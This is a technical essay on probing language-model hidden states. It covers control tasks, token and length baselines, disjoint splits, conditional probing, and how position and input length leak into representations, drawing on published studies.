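The meaning of a low selectivity depends on the task. In Li and Subramani's study, selectivity for lexemes was close to zero at every depth. Early-layer accuracy on the real task was 0.8 to 1.0, so accuracy on the random labels must have been nearly as high. But naming a word's lexeme largely involves recognizing the word and recalling a label, so the real task is almost the same as the control task. The high control accuracy is the more useful result for assessing token shortcuts, because it shows that a linear probe on early layers can attach arbitrary labels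 to words.

### An objection to penalizing memorization

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea behind selectivity. They hold that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a hidden state R and a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T before seeing the hidden state R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average log loss can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so H(T) minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, rejecting an accurate probe because it also memorizes well means choosing a worse estimate. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only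 that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because the probe can learn the task only from information in the representation.

The objection is sound if selectivity is meant to measure how much information a hidden state contains, but defenders of selectivity can use the same theory to reply. Pimentel and colleagues show that the hidden states of a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence itself, on the mild assumption that no two contexts produce identical vectors. By that measure, a language model's representation is never better than the raw text. Anyone who wants to know what the model has made easy to read therefore has to limit the probe in some way. Pimentel and colleagues themselves say that "ease of extraction" needs a more formal definition.

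Another reply, a practical one, is that mutual information is defined for one fixed distribution of data. A memorized link between a word and a label is real information on that distribution, but it doesn't help with words missing from the training set, and it causes errors if the link changes. Someone who will run a probe on new inputs has good reason to ask how it predicts labels, even if every way of predicting them counts equally as information.

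### Why high selectivity does not clear a probe

Selectivity measures a probe's ability to learn random links between words and labels, but the confound in a dataset is a real link, which often follows a pattern that the probe can learn without memorizing words. Suppose true statements end in nouns and false ones in verbs, with 2,000 different final words that each appear once. A linear probe could learn a direction that separates nouns from verbs and apply it to words it has never seen. On the control task, it would perform at chance, because every test word would be new. Its selectivity would be very high even though it had learned only the part of speech of the last word.

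A linear probe can have a selectivity of 26 points on part-of-speech tagging, even though context appears to add little to that task. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states with embeddings that depend only on the word, not its context. BERT gave a higher estimate of the information about part of speech in only five of eleven languages, and they concluded that the word alone supplies most of what a tagger needs. Their models and most of their languages differ from Hewitt and Liang's, so the comparison is indirect.

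Control tasks fail in the opposite way when there are few possible read tokens. With only a full stop and an exclamation mark, the random draw gives both the same label half the time, which makes the control task trivial. Otherwise, the ending determines the control label, and a probe that recognizes punctuation gets close to 100%. Probes A and B would then both have a selectivity of about 85 − 100 = −15 points, even though one relies on the ending much more.

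### Baselines for the token alone

A token-ID baseline directly measures the real link between the read token's identity and the label. It receives only the ID of the read token and predicts whichever label was more common for that ID in the training data. In the punctuation example it scores 80%, so the probes' 85% is only 5 points better than using token identity alone. The baseline can be too weak when there are many different read tokens. In the example of 2,000 nouns and verbs, no test word appears in the training data, so the baseline can only guess and scores 50%, even though the last word determines the label.

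A layer-0 baseline covers that case by training the same kind of probe on the read token's input embedding. Embeddings of similar words tend to be similar, so the baseline can learn the difference between nouns and verbs and extend it to new words. Pimentel and colleagues give the theoretical ordering. If W is the word's identity and e(W) its embedding, then:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; W) ≥ I(T; e(W))

An embedding can't hold more information about the label than the token identity it is computed from. But with limited training data, a classifier may learn much more easily from the embedding, so it makes sense to run both baselines and compare the probe with whichever scores higher.

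The layer-0 vector should come straight from the embedding table. In a model with learned absolute positions, the initial hidden state also includes a position vector, so a baseline trained on it would mix token identity with input length. Layer numbering can also cause mistakes, because Feucht and colleagues number the embedding layer −1 and the next layer 0, while other code numbers the embedding layer 0. A baseline mistakenly trained on the first layer's output already includes some context.

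He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, use related baselines in a study of what models encode at different stages of training. One is a probe on the prompt tokens alone, which tests whether surface features are enough to predict the label. Another is a probe on the same model before any training. The model's random weights still give different tokens different vectors, so whatever this probe decodes comes from the input and the architecture, not from training. A third probe receives random numbers in place of hidden states, which tests whether the classifier can fit inputs unrelated to the task.

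### Splits that share no word types

A type-disjoint split puts each distinct word in either the training set or the test set, so memorizing the labels of training words doesn't help the probe on the test set. If the read token is always a full stop or an exclamation mark, this means training on statements that end in full stops and testing on those that end in exclamation marks. The ending is constant during training, so the probe can't learn to use it. The new ending may still shift all the test scores, so AUROC is a safer measure than accuracy at the threshold set in training.

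*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) uses such splits to study letter counting. Language models are poor at questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple", and the researchers tested whether the hidden states contain the answer. They trained a linear probe for each letter and read it at three places: individual tokens, the last token of the word, and the last token of the prompt. For individual tokens, no token appears in more than one split, and in the other two settings no word does.

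In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on individual tokens was above 90% in the early layers. It stayed above 80% at the last token of the word and was consistently below 80% at the end of the prompt. Datta and colleagues argue that control tasks are unnecessary here because a probe cannot have memorized the counts for words it has never seen, and because a token's ID does not encode its spelling.

The argument deals with memorization of whole words, but other shortcuts remain. When the tokenizer splits a word, the probe reads only its last token, and words in the training and test sets can share that token even if no word appears in both. A probe could therefore learn that a certain final token usually goes with a certain count. Longer words also tend to contain more copies of any given letter. If the hidden state reflects word length, a probe could use length to predict the count for unseen words as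 easily as for words in the training set. Splitting the data by final token as well as by word would address the first problem. For the second, one could compare the probe with a baseline that receives only the word's length.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, make the separation stricter by using two vocabularies with no words in common. Their sequences follow abstract patterns such as ABBA, which could be "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. Each input contains two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third, and the probe has to identify which of six patterns they follow. They train the probe on one vocabulary and test it on the other, then swap the two and average the accuracies. All six patterns are four words long, so the probe can't use length to distinguish them.

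Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. A probe that had only learned to recognize "cat" or "dog" could only guess in the other vocabulary, so this transfer is good evidence for something more abstract than particular words. It is convincing partly because the researchers built the data themselves and could use the same patterns in both vocabularies. In natural text, the classes can differ in the same superficial way on both sides of a disjoint split. For example, if true statements end in nouns and false ones in verbs on both sides, a probe that learns this shortcut will also transfer.

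### Conditional probing

When a probe beats a token-only baseline, the difference between their accuracies doesn't necessarily equal what the hidden state adds. Suppose the token-ID baseline and the probe both score 80%. They may be right about the same inputs, or the probe may have learned something different that happens to be equally accurate. Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *Conditional probing* (2021), measures the addition itself. It trains two probes of the same kind:

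- One receives the baseline b, such as the token's ID or embedding, together with a block of zeros.
- The other receives b together with the hidden state h.

The first probe's average log loss minus the second's is the information that this kind of probe can extract from h beyond b. Both probes have access to the token, so decoding it from h gives the second probe no advantage.

In the punctuation example, half the statements are true, so the label has 1 bit of uncertainty before the ending is known. Among statements with full stops, 75% are true, which leaves 0.81 bits. Among those with exclamation marks, 12.5% are true, which leaves 0.54 bits. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54, or about 0.70 bits. If a probe given both the ending and the hidden state has a test loss of 0.45 bits, the hidden state has added about 0.25 bits of information about the label.

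Pimentel and colleagues had already derived a similar quantity, called gain. It is the information about the probed property T in the hidden state R, minus the information about T in a function of R, such as the word's identity W. They prove that it equals the conditional mutual information I(T; R | W). Gain assumes an ideal probe, while conditional probing measures what a chosen family of probes can use. The choice of family matters because a linear probe on b and h, for example, can give each token its own threshold but must use the same direction in h for all of them. It would miss a signal that points one way at a full stop and the opposite way at an exclamation mark.

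Conditioning can also change conclusions about which layers encode a property. When Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues conditioned on word embeddings that ignore context, they found part-of-speech information in deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested. A plain probe favours early layers because the word is easy to recognize there, and that advantage disappears once the probe receives the word separately. But the baseline must fully represent the suspected confound, and giving the probe the last token doesn't control for words elsewhere in the input.

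### Probing for the token itself

A parallel probe takes the same vectors as the main probe but predicts the identity of the visible token instead of the property of interest. It tests whether the main probe could use token identity as a shortcut, while a token-ID baseline tests whether that shortcut would predict the label.

Zhang and colleagues use a probe for the identity of the last visible word alongside their pattern probe. The word's identity became harder to recover in the middle layers, where patterns transferred best between vocabularies. They take the two results as evidence that these layers turn information about particular words into information about relations between words.

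Both probes read a layer's update, h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ, which is what the layer adds to the residual stream, so the falling curve does not show that the hidden states lose the word. Subtracting h_ℓ removes everything the stream already contained, including the word's embedding. A layer may add nothing about the word while the stream still carries it, and a probe on the full hidden state could use it. The two accuracies are also hard to compare because the token probe works within one vocabulary, on compressed vectors, and with a different set of classes. For a probe on hidden states, a parallel probe is informative only if it reads the same hidden states, preferably with the same type of classifier and the same training inputs.

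### Balancing answer tokens

Many probes for truth or knowledge read a token that is itself an answer. The researcher adds "Yes" or "No" to a question, or "A" or "B" to a multiple-choice item, and trains the probe to predict whether the answer is correct. If "Yes" is correct more often than "No", the probe can partly predict the label from the token's identity alone.

Including each question with both answers doesn't solve the problem if one answer is correct more often than the other, for example if "Yes" is correct for 70 of 100 questions.

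| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in "Yes" | 70 | 30 |
| Ends in "No" | 30 | 70 |

Each class has 100 inputs and each answer appears 100 times, but a rule that labels "Yes" correct and "No" incorrect is still right 70% of the time. "Yes" must be the correct answer to half of the questions for this rule's accuracy to fall to 50%. Presenting each multiple-choice item in both orders has the same effect, because the correct option is then "A" once and "B" once. All versions of an item should be in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe isn't tested on questions it was trained on.

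He et al. instead read the hidden state before any answer appears, in tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Their probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predicts which answer is right. They balance the labels, such as by using equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, and in most of their tests they keep prompts that share a noun or a pair of names in the same fold. They still need their probe on the prompt tokens themselves, because the words can perfectly predict even a balanced label, as "key" and "keys" predict number.

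A different method removes the average effect of the answer token after extraction. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which presents a way to find a truth direction without labels. They write each question twice, once with each answer, and normalize the two sets of hidden states separately. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of each dimension within a set, the calculation is:

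h̃_Yes = (h_Yes − μ_Yes) / σ_Yes

h̃_No = (h_No − μ_No) / σ_No

Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two sets would be the final word. Afterwards, both sets have a mean of zero, so every linear probe has the same average score on both. A nonlinear probe might still tell them apart, because the dimensions can covary differently in each set.

Separate normalization can also remove part of the signal. If correct answers shift the hidden state by a vector t, the "Yes" mean in the unbalanced example contains 0.7t and the "No" mean contains 0.3t. Ignoring scaling, subtracting these means leaves correct "Yes" inputs at +0.3t and correct "No" inputs at +0.7t. Both are still above zero, but the correct "Yes" inputs are closer to it, so noise can more easily push them below it. With balanced questions, both would be at +0.5t.

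Burns, Ye and colleagues train their probe to give the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question probabilities that add up to one and are far from 50%. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth can satisfy this objective. Any two-valued feature of the question works if the probe can report the feature for one version and its opposite for the other.

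Researchers tested the problem on film reviews, where the probe was supposed to find whether a review was positive. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each question, before the "Yes" or "No". Several unsupervised methods, including that of Burns, Ye and colleagues, tended to separate the reviews by the added word instead of by sentiment. Normalization could not help, because each added word appeared equally in the "Yes" and "No" sets. Balancing the words across sentiments could not help either, because they were already random with respect to sentiment. An unsupervised method has no labels to favor sentiment over other prominent features, whereas a probe trained on sentiment labels would gain nothing by learning the added word.

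## How position and input length reach the hidden state

Using the same read token in every input prevents a probe from using the token's identity as a shortcut, but the token's hidden state can still reflect how much text comes before it. This is expected with learned absolute positions. Rotary encodings represent only the distances between tokens, but rotary models also carry information about absolute position, partly because of the causal mask.

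### How the causal mask reveals position

Number the tokens from 0, and suppose that the attention score between tokens i and j depends only on their distance, as f(i − j). The softmax, the step that turns scores into weights summing to one, then gives token j this weight in the attention of token i:

a_ij = exp(f(i − j)) / Z_i, where Z_i = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))

The numerator depends only on distance, but under the causal mask the denominator Z_i has i + 1 terms, so it grows with each preceding token.

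Under uniform attention, every term equals 1 and the first token's weight is 1/(i + 1). The table shows how that weight changes with position, and how much it falls if ten more tokens precede the one being read.

| Position i | Weight on the first token | Fall after ten more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

If the first token's vector has a component of size c in some direction and the others have none, the attention head's weighted average has a component of c/(i + 1) in that direction. The head adds its output to the hidden state, so a later layer or a probe can read the position there.

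Attention that favours nearby tokens limits the signal to even shorter inputs. Suppose exp(f(d)) is 0.9^d, so each step back reduces the term by 10%. Z_i then levels off at 10, and a token's weight on itself is 0.213 at position 5, 0.112 at position 20 and 0.100 at position 200. This head could help a probe distinguish 5-token statements from 20-token ones, but not 200-token texts from 400-token ones. This mechanism is therefore more likely to affect datasets of single sentences than datasets of long documents.

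### Position in models without encodings

Early evidence for the effect of the mask came from models with no position encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained such models, which predicted text nearly as well as models with encodings. They then trained a small neural network on each layer's hidden states to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. The network did no better than chance at the start of the model, but position became decodable within four layers, and by the middle layer the network was about as accurate as for a model with learned absolute positions. Its position predictions were most accurate near the beginning of a text, as the derivation above suggests.

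Haviv and colleagues conjectured that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens come before each one. Bidirectional attention doesn't allow this, because every token attends to the whole text. When they trained a bidirectional model without position encodings, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 147, compared with about 4 for the same kind of model with position encodings.

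*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, by Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), proved that the first layer of a causal model without positional encodings can compute each token's absolute position and write it into the hidden state. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. When the researchers trained models without positional encodings, the attention patterns were closest to those of models with a relative encoding, which represents distances between tokens.

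Later work also questions whether the causal mask acts as a full position encoding. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models were trained on data that rewarded attention to particular positions. Those with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour the beginning of a text but not the end, while those with rotary encodings could learn both. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) offers another explanation for how position information arises without an encoding, based on similarity between the embeddings of nearby tokens. Even without a full encoding, a probe can use any part of the hidden state that varies consistently with position.

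Bidirectional models with rotary positions are a useful comparison because they use the same encoding without a causal mask. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), probes on such a model explained 6% to 32% of the variance in absolute position, depending on the layer. For a version with absolute positions, they explained at least 97% in each of the first three layers measured. Rotary positions alone therefore give little information about where a token is.

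### Measuring the leak in Llama, Qwen and Mistral

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position affects attention in three rotary models. They used 64 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long. For each attention head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens and fitted two regressions to the attention scores. The baseline regression has a separate free parameter for every distance i − j, so it can fit any pattern that depends on distance alone. The full regression adds i and j themselves. The leakage is the extra share of variance that the full regression explains:

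ΔR² = R²(distance, i and j) − R²(distance alone)

The flexible baseline matters because rotary scores vary with distance as a sum of cosines. A straight line would fit that pattern badly, and the remaining effect of distance could appear in the regression as an effect of absolute position.

The researchers then removed the causal mask without retraining the models. Every token could attend to all 256 tokens, so the softmax denominator had the same number of terms at every position. They attributed the leakage that disappeared to the mask and the rest to position information in the hidden states. The table gives the average leakage by the position of the attending token, along with the mask's share for the first five positions.

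| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| Positions 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| Positions 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| Positions 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Positions 0–4, mask removed | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| Mask's share, positions 0–4 | 62% | 80% | 49% |

With the mask in place, leakage falls about fourfold after the first five tokens and halves again by positions 12 to 24. It is small after the first 25 tokens. Llama leaked about as much on random tokens as on natural text, so the leakage doesn't depend on the passages' content.

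The mask's share of the leakage is less certain than the concentration of leakage in early positions, because the share depends on the averaging method. For Mistral, it is 49% over the first five positions, 88% when comparing average leakage over the whole text, and 34% when averaging the ratios from each layer. Qwen is the only model in which the mask accounts for most of the leakage on all three calculations.

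The split between mask and hidden states is also approximate. Ruscio and colleagues say they fitted the scores before the softmax, and the denominator enters only when the softmax is applied. The mask can therefore change these scores only through the hidden states produced by earlier layers. Removing the mask also makes the model run in a way it never did during training.

These figures measure attention, not probe accuracy, so a ΔR² of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any particular AUROC. A probe could still read length from longer inputs despite the low leakage after 25 tokens, because it can combine weak signals from thousands of dimensions, including signals accumulated over many layers.

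Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, averaged the hidden states at each position over 2,000 random strings of length 1,000 and searched for single dimensions whose value rises or falls steadily with position. They found such dimensions in most layers of the causal models they examined, including those with rotary position embeddings. They discarded the first 30 tokens, so these trends lie beyond the range where Ruscio and colleagues found most of the leakage. Because the trends are averages over many strings, position will be harder to read from one dimension of a single hidden state.

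In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. In layers 2 to 8, they prevented the tokens of the pair with that key from attending to anything before the pair. They did not change the mask in layers 15 to 20, yet attention to the pair increased there. For pairs in the middle of the list, it rose almost to the level of pairs at the beginning. The hidden states must have carried the effect of the mask from the earlier layers to the later ones. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of visible tokens, because hiding the earlier text also removes its content.

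### What the first token passes on

In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer depends only on which token it is. Llama and Mistral automatically add a start token before the text, which makes the hidden state at position 0 the same for every input. When Ruscio and colleagues ran eight prompts through each model, the hidden state at position 0 was identical across prompts in every layer they checked.

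Later tokens often direct much of their attention to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. The sink contributes to the leakage that remains without the mask. In Llama, replacing the start token's embedding with a random token's reduced this leakage by 40% over the first five positions. Ruscio and colleagues did not identify the sources of the other 60%.

Qwen2.5 doesn't add a start token, so the first token of the text occupies position 0 and its hidden state varies from input to input. To test whether attention heads carry information about this token to later positions, Ruscio and colleagues wrote 300 prompts that differed only in their first token and recorded the heads' output at position 64. Two heads at layer 5 gave the first token at least 99.7% of their attention. The token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction in which each head's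 output varied, compared with about zero when the labels were randomly shuffled.

These percentages show that information about the first token's identity can reach a token 64 positions later. They don't show how much the first token would affect the heads in ordinary text, because nothing else in the prompts varied. If harmful requests in a dataset tend to begin with "How" and harmless ones with "Write", a probe at the last token of a Qwen prompt could use that difference, even if every prompt ends in the same token. Putting the same token at the start of every input would make position 0 uninformative, but other heads could still attend to "How" or "Write" at its new position.

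### Position numbers and preceding tokens

A token's position number, which the software assigns, is separate from the number of tokens before it. The two usually increase together, but the position numbers can be changed without changing the text. Raising every position number by the same amount leaves a rotary model's hidden states unchanged, because it changes neither the distances between tokens nor the number of terms in each softmax denominator. Kasa and colleagues proved this invariance for padding.

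Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, tested 33 public models by shifting position numbers in several ways, including left padding. Twenty-one of the models used rotary positions or ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. In 32-bit precision, the shifts changed only 40 of these models' 948,000 answers. The other 12 models used absolute positions, and a shift of 256 positions lowered their accuracy by 13 to 52 percentage points.

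Leaving a gap in the position numbers affected all three kinds of model. The researchers kept the original numbers at the beginning of the prompt and started the rest 64 positions later. This altered some of the distances between tokens, and accuracy changed by as much as 44 points. A rotary model is therefore insensitive to shifting all position numbers by the same amount, but sensitive to changes in the distances between them.

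Because of rounding, shifting every position number by the same amount can change a model's computation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, applied such a shift to Llama-2-7B. In bf16, the 16-bit format, the attention weights changed, mostly for attention to the first token, and the underlying scores for that token changed more in longer texts. In 32-bit precision, the effect disappeared. These changes need not alter many answers. In bf16, nearly all the rotary models that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested stayed within 2.2 points of their original accuracy. But hidden states can differ slightly even when answers agree.

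Adding text before a statement does more than shift the statement's position. If a 50-token introduction precedes a statement, the distances within the statement stay the same, but each of its tokens can now attend to 50 more tokens, which add terms to the softmax denominator and value vectors to the weighted average. The first token of the input is also farther from the statement.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) compares the same continuation after two prompts of different lengths. With rotary positions, the attention score between two continuation tokens is the same function of their hidden states and distance, whatever the prompt length. The continuation tokens also start with the same embeddings in both cases. Any difference in a token's hidden state between the two cases must therefore begin with attention to the prompt.

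The last token's attention can depend on input length even if the earlier text has no relevant content. If every input ends with the same five tokens and attention is uniform, the last token gives 5/25 (20%) of its attention to those five tokens after a 20-token prompt, but only 5/205 (2.4%) after a 200-token prompt. It therefore receives a different mix of vectors, even though it and the four tokens before it are the same in both inputs.

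### Length that a model tracks

The causal mask makes length available whether or not it helps prediction. When predictions do depend on length, training can produce a more precise representation of it. For example, in text wrapped at a fixed width, the model must track length to predict when a line will break.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model could predict the breaks correctly with high probability at every width. To do this, it compares the number of characters in the current line with the usual line width, then checks whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

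A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. Classifiers trained for each count from 1 to 150 had a typical error of 5 characters. A probe on the hidden state can therefore distinguish a line of 30 characters from one of 60 very well, but not from one of 31.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count and found that the 150 averages form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe can read the count from this curve, but a straight-line correction for length may not remove all of it. They also found ten features, or learned patterns of activation, that each respond to a range of counts. The ranges overlap and widen as the count increases, so the representation is less precise in longer lines.

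Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count by altering how the hidden state represents it. Deleting the directions that represent the count made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. In a line of 42 characters, they also replaced the part of the hidden state that represents the count with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

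This count restarts on each new line. In an input without line breaks, it would equal the number of characters from the start of the input to the read token, so a probe trained on single-line statements could detect each statement's length at its final full stop. But the experiments used wrapped text, so they don't show how precisely the model tracks characters when nothing in the text suggests a line break is coming.

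Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, examined a related ability in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, starting with requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". Three attention heads in layer 18 read the requested length from the prompt, and their combined output grew as the sentence approached that length.

They then tested whether the model could infer a length from earlier text. Each prompt contained random strings of equal length, enclosed in backticks, and the model had to predict where the third string would end. The researchers suspected that the closing backtick of each string stored its length. To test this, they took a prompt with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the hidden states at the first two closing backticks with those from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters.

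After the replacement, the model usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when it processed the prompt with the shorter strings directly. The closing backtick was the same token in both prompts, so the length could not have come from the token's identity. Its hidden state carried the length of the preceding string, and the model used that information later.

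Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar representation for DNA sequences and for lengths stated in words. The representation had the same kind of curved geometry as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To see where else the model uses the three heads, they searched ordinary text for passages that produced strong countdown signals. The signals appeared near the ends of cryptographic hashes, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles, all of which have predictable lengths.

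The backtick experiment is direct evidence that a constant token can carry information about length, but it used repeated strings whose length helped to predict what came next. A full stop at the end of an ordinary statement may hold a less precise count, or only the weaker signal from the causal mask. Even a rough signal may be enough for a probe to separate the classes if one is usually much longer than the other.

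Controls for token identity can't detect whether a probe is relying on input length. Suppose every statement in a balanced dataset ends in a full stop, and the true statements tend to be longer. The token-ID and layer-0 baselines would both score 50%, because the last token and its embedding are always the same. A probe on a later layer could still score well above 50% by reading length from the full stop's hidden state.

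## Measuring length with baselines and removing it by regression

Researchers can measure how much a probe relies on input length by first training a shortcut-only baseline that receives only the token count. They can then use regression to remove the part of the hidden state that varies linearly with token count, and train a new probe on the remainder to see how well it still predicts.

### Three scores to compare

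Write L for an input's token count and h_k for dimension k of its hidden state. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the length-only baseline on L.
2. For each dimension, fit the line a_k + b_k·L to h_k by least squares, using only the training inputs.
3. Subtract the fitted value from every training and test input, which leaves the residual r_k = h_k − a_k − b_k·L.
4. Train a new probe on the residuals, with the same settings and data splits as the original.
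5. Compare the test scores of the original probe, the new probe and the baseline.

Steps 2 and 3 are called residualization. Fitting the lines only on the training inputs keeps information about the test inputs out of the features. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* describes a pilot study, since retracted, that leaked such information through a different preprocessing step, rescaling sentence embeddings with statistics from the same 48 sentences it used for evaluation. Because there were far fewer sentences than dimensions, the leak let the regression almost reproduce the label of each held-out sentence. The pilot concluded that an encoder from 2021 was much worse than a modern one, but a larger study with separate test data reversed that conclusion. The danger is smaller when residualizing on length, which fits only two numbers per dimension, but avoiding it takes no extra work.

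Di Cicco applied the full procedure to the probe for code correctness, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model solved 178 of 444 programming tasks on the first attempt. Di Cicco randomly split the tasks 50 times, with 80% for training, and used cross-validation within each training set to choose the layer and regularization strength.

| Input to the classifier | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
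| Hidden state, residualized on prompt length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length, logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, small neural network | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, gradient boosting | 0.649 |
| Prompt length, random forest | 0.642 |

The last three baselines can learn curved or stepped rules. Logistic regression on length can only rank inputs by increasing or decreasing length, so it would miss a pattern where the model does best on medium-length prompts. Since none of the flexible baselines did better, 0.66 is probably close to the best that length alone can achieve on these tasks. A classifier that used only length, however the hidden state encodes it, could therefore not reach 0.842.

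The same argument already applies to the original 0.881. Residualization also shows that the probe can do nearly as well without the straight-line part of length. But the drop of 0.039 doesn't measure how much of the score came from length, because the regression may have removed some real signal, and the residualized probe may still benefit from length information that a straight line missed. So 0.842 could be too low or too high as an estimate of what the probe could do without length.

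Di Cicco gives 95% intervals of about ±0.01 for these averages, but all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks, so the intervals don't measure how much the scores would vary on new tasks. By a standard approximation, the standard error of an AUROC in this range is about 0.02 for 178 passes and 266 failures. The lead of 0.185 over the length baseline is much larger than that, though it comes from only one model, as Di Cicco notes.

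### Baselines with more than length

A length-only baseline can understate what surface features explain, because inputs also differ in their words. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) compared a linear probe with baselines based on the prompt's length and the words in it. The probe takes the hidden states from all layers at the last prompt token, joined into one vector, and predicts the length of the model's reply in tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they trained the baselines as ridge regressions (linear regressions with a penalty on large weights). The length features were the prompt's token, character and word counts. The word features were counts of terms from a 5,000-term vocabulary, with more weight on terms that occur in few prompts.

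| Predictor | Mean error in tokens | Improvement on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Same median length for every prompt | 58.7 | |
| Length features | 52.4 | 6.3 |
| Word features | 52.0 | 6.7 |
| Length and word features | 50.5 | 8.2 |
| Probe | 42.3 | 16.4 |

Length alone achieves 38% of the probe's improvement, and length and words together achieve half. Their separate improvements add up to 13.0 tokens, but using both gives an improvement of only 8.2, so much of their information overlaps.

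"Half" compares two scores and does not mean that half of the probe's signal comes from surface features. The probe might use those features and add to them, or it might reach its score largely through other evidence. Conditional probing, with the surface features as the baseline, could measure what the probe adds. Merzouk and colleagues compared the probe with surface features on only one of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

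They also estimated how much improvement was possible. The model samples its replies at random, so the same prompt can produce replies of different lengths. Across ten replies to each test problem, each reply's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. No predictor that sees only the prompt can be expected to do much better than that. The median baseline's error is 23.9 tokens above this floor. The probe closes 69% of that gap, and the surface features close 34%.

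A second probe reads every token of the reply and predicts how many remain. It could use position as a shortcut, because a later token usually has fewer tokens after it. Merzouk and colleagues therefore built a countdown baseline, which takes the length predicted at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. On the same model and dataset, the error is 70.2 tokens for always guessing the median, 44.0 for the countdown and 36.6 for the probe. The countdown therefore achieves more than three-quarters of the probe's improvement over the median without reading any hidden state after the prompt. The probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations.

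### Removing length from the predictions

Residualization changes what the probe receives. Partial correlation leaves the probe as it is and removes length from its predictions and from the target. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* uses it on its probes for the number of propositions in a sentence, which it compares with human counts. The method regresses both the predictions and the human counts on token count, then correlates what is left, using ranks. For predictions p, target y and length L, a partial correlation is:

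ρ(p, y | L) = (ρ_py − ρ_pL · ρ_yL) / √((1 − ρ_pL²)(1 − ρ_yL²))

Suppose a probe's predictions correlate at 0.8 with the human counts, and both correlate at 0.8 with length. The partial correlation between predictions and counts, controlling for length, is (0.8 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.44. If the predictions correlated with the counts at 0.64, the partial correlation would be zero, because their shared association with length would account for the whole correlation.

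The three probes in the study have partial correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. The correlation for token count falls from 0.810 to −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. This was bound to happen, since a token count contains no information beyond itself. The correlation for CPIDR, a program that counts ideas from parts of speech, falls from 0.659 to −0.18, so its apparent skill on these sentences came from length.

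Partial correlation also relies on a regression, which may fit the effect of length badly. The study's test on pairs of sentences with equal token counts needs no regression. The probes beat chance on this test, while CPIDR picks the sentence with more propositions in 41.6% of the 2,341 pairs, which is worse than guessing. For a two-class probe, the equivalent is an AUROC computed only over pairs of a positive and a negative example with equal token counts. The dataset as a whole does not need to be length-matched.

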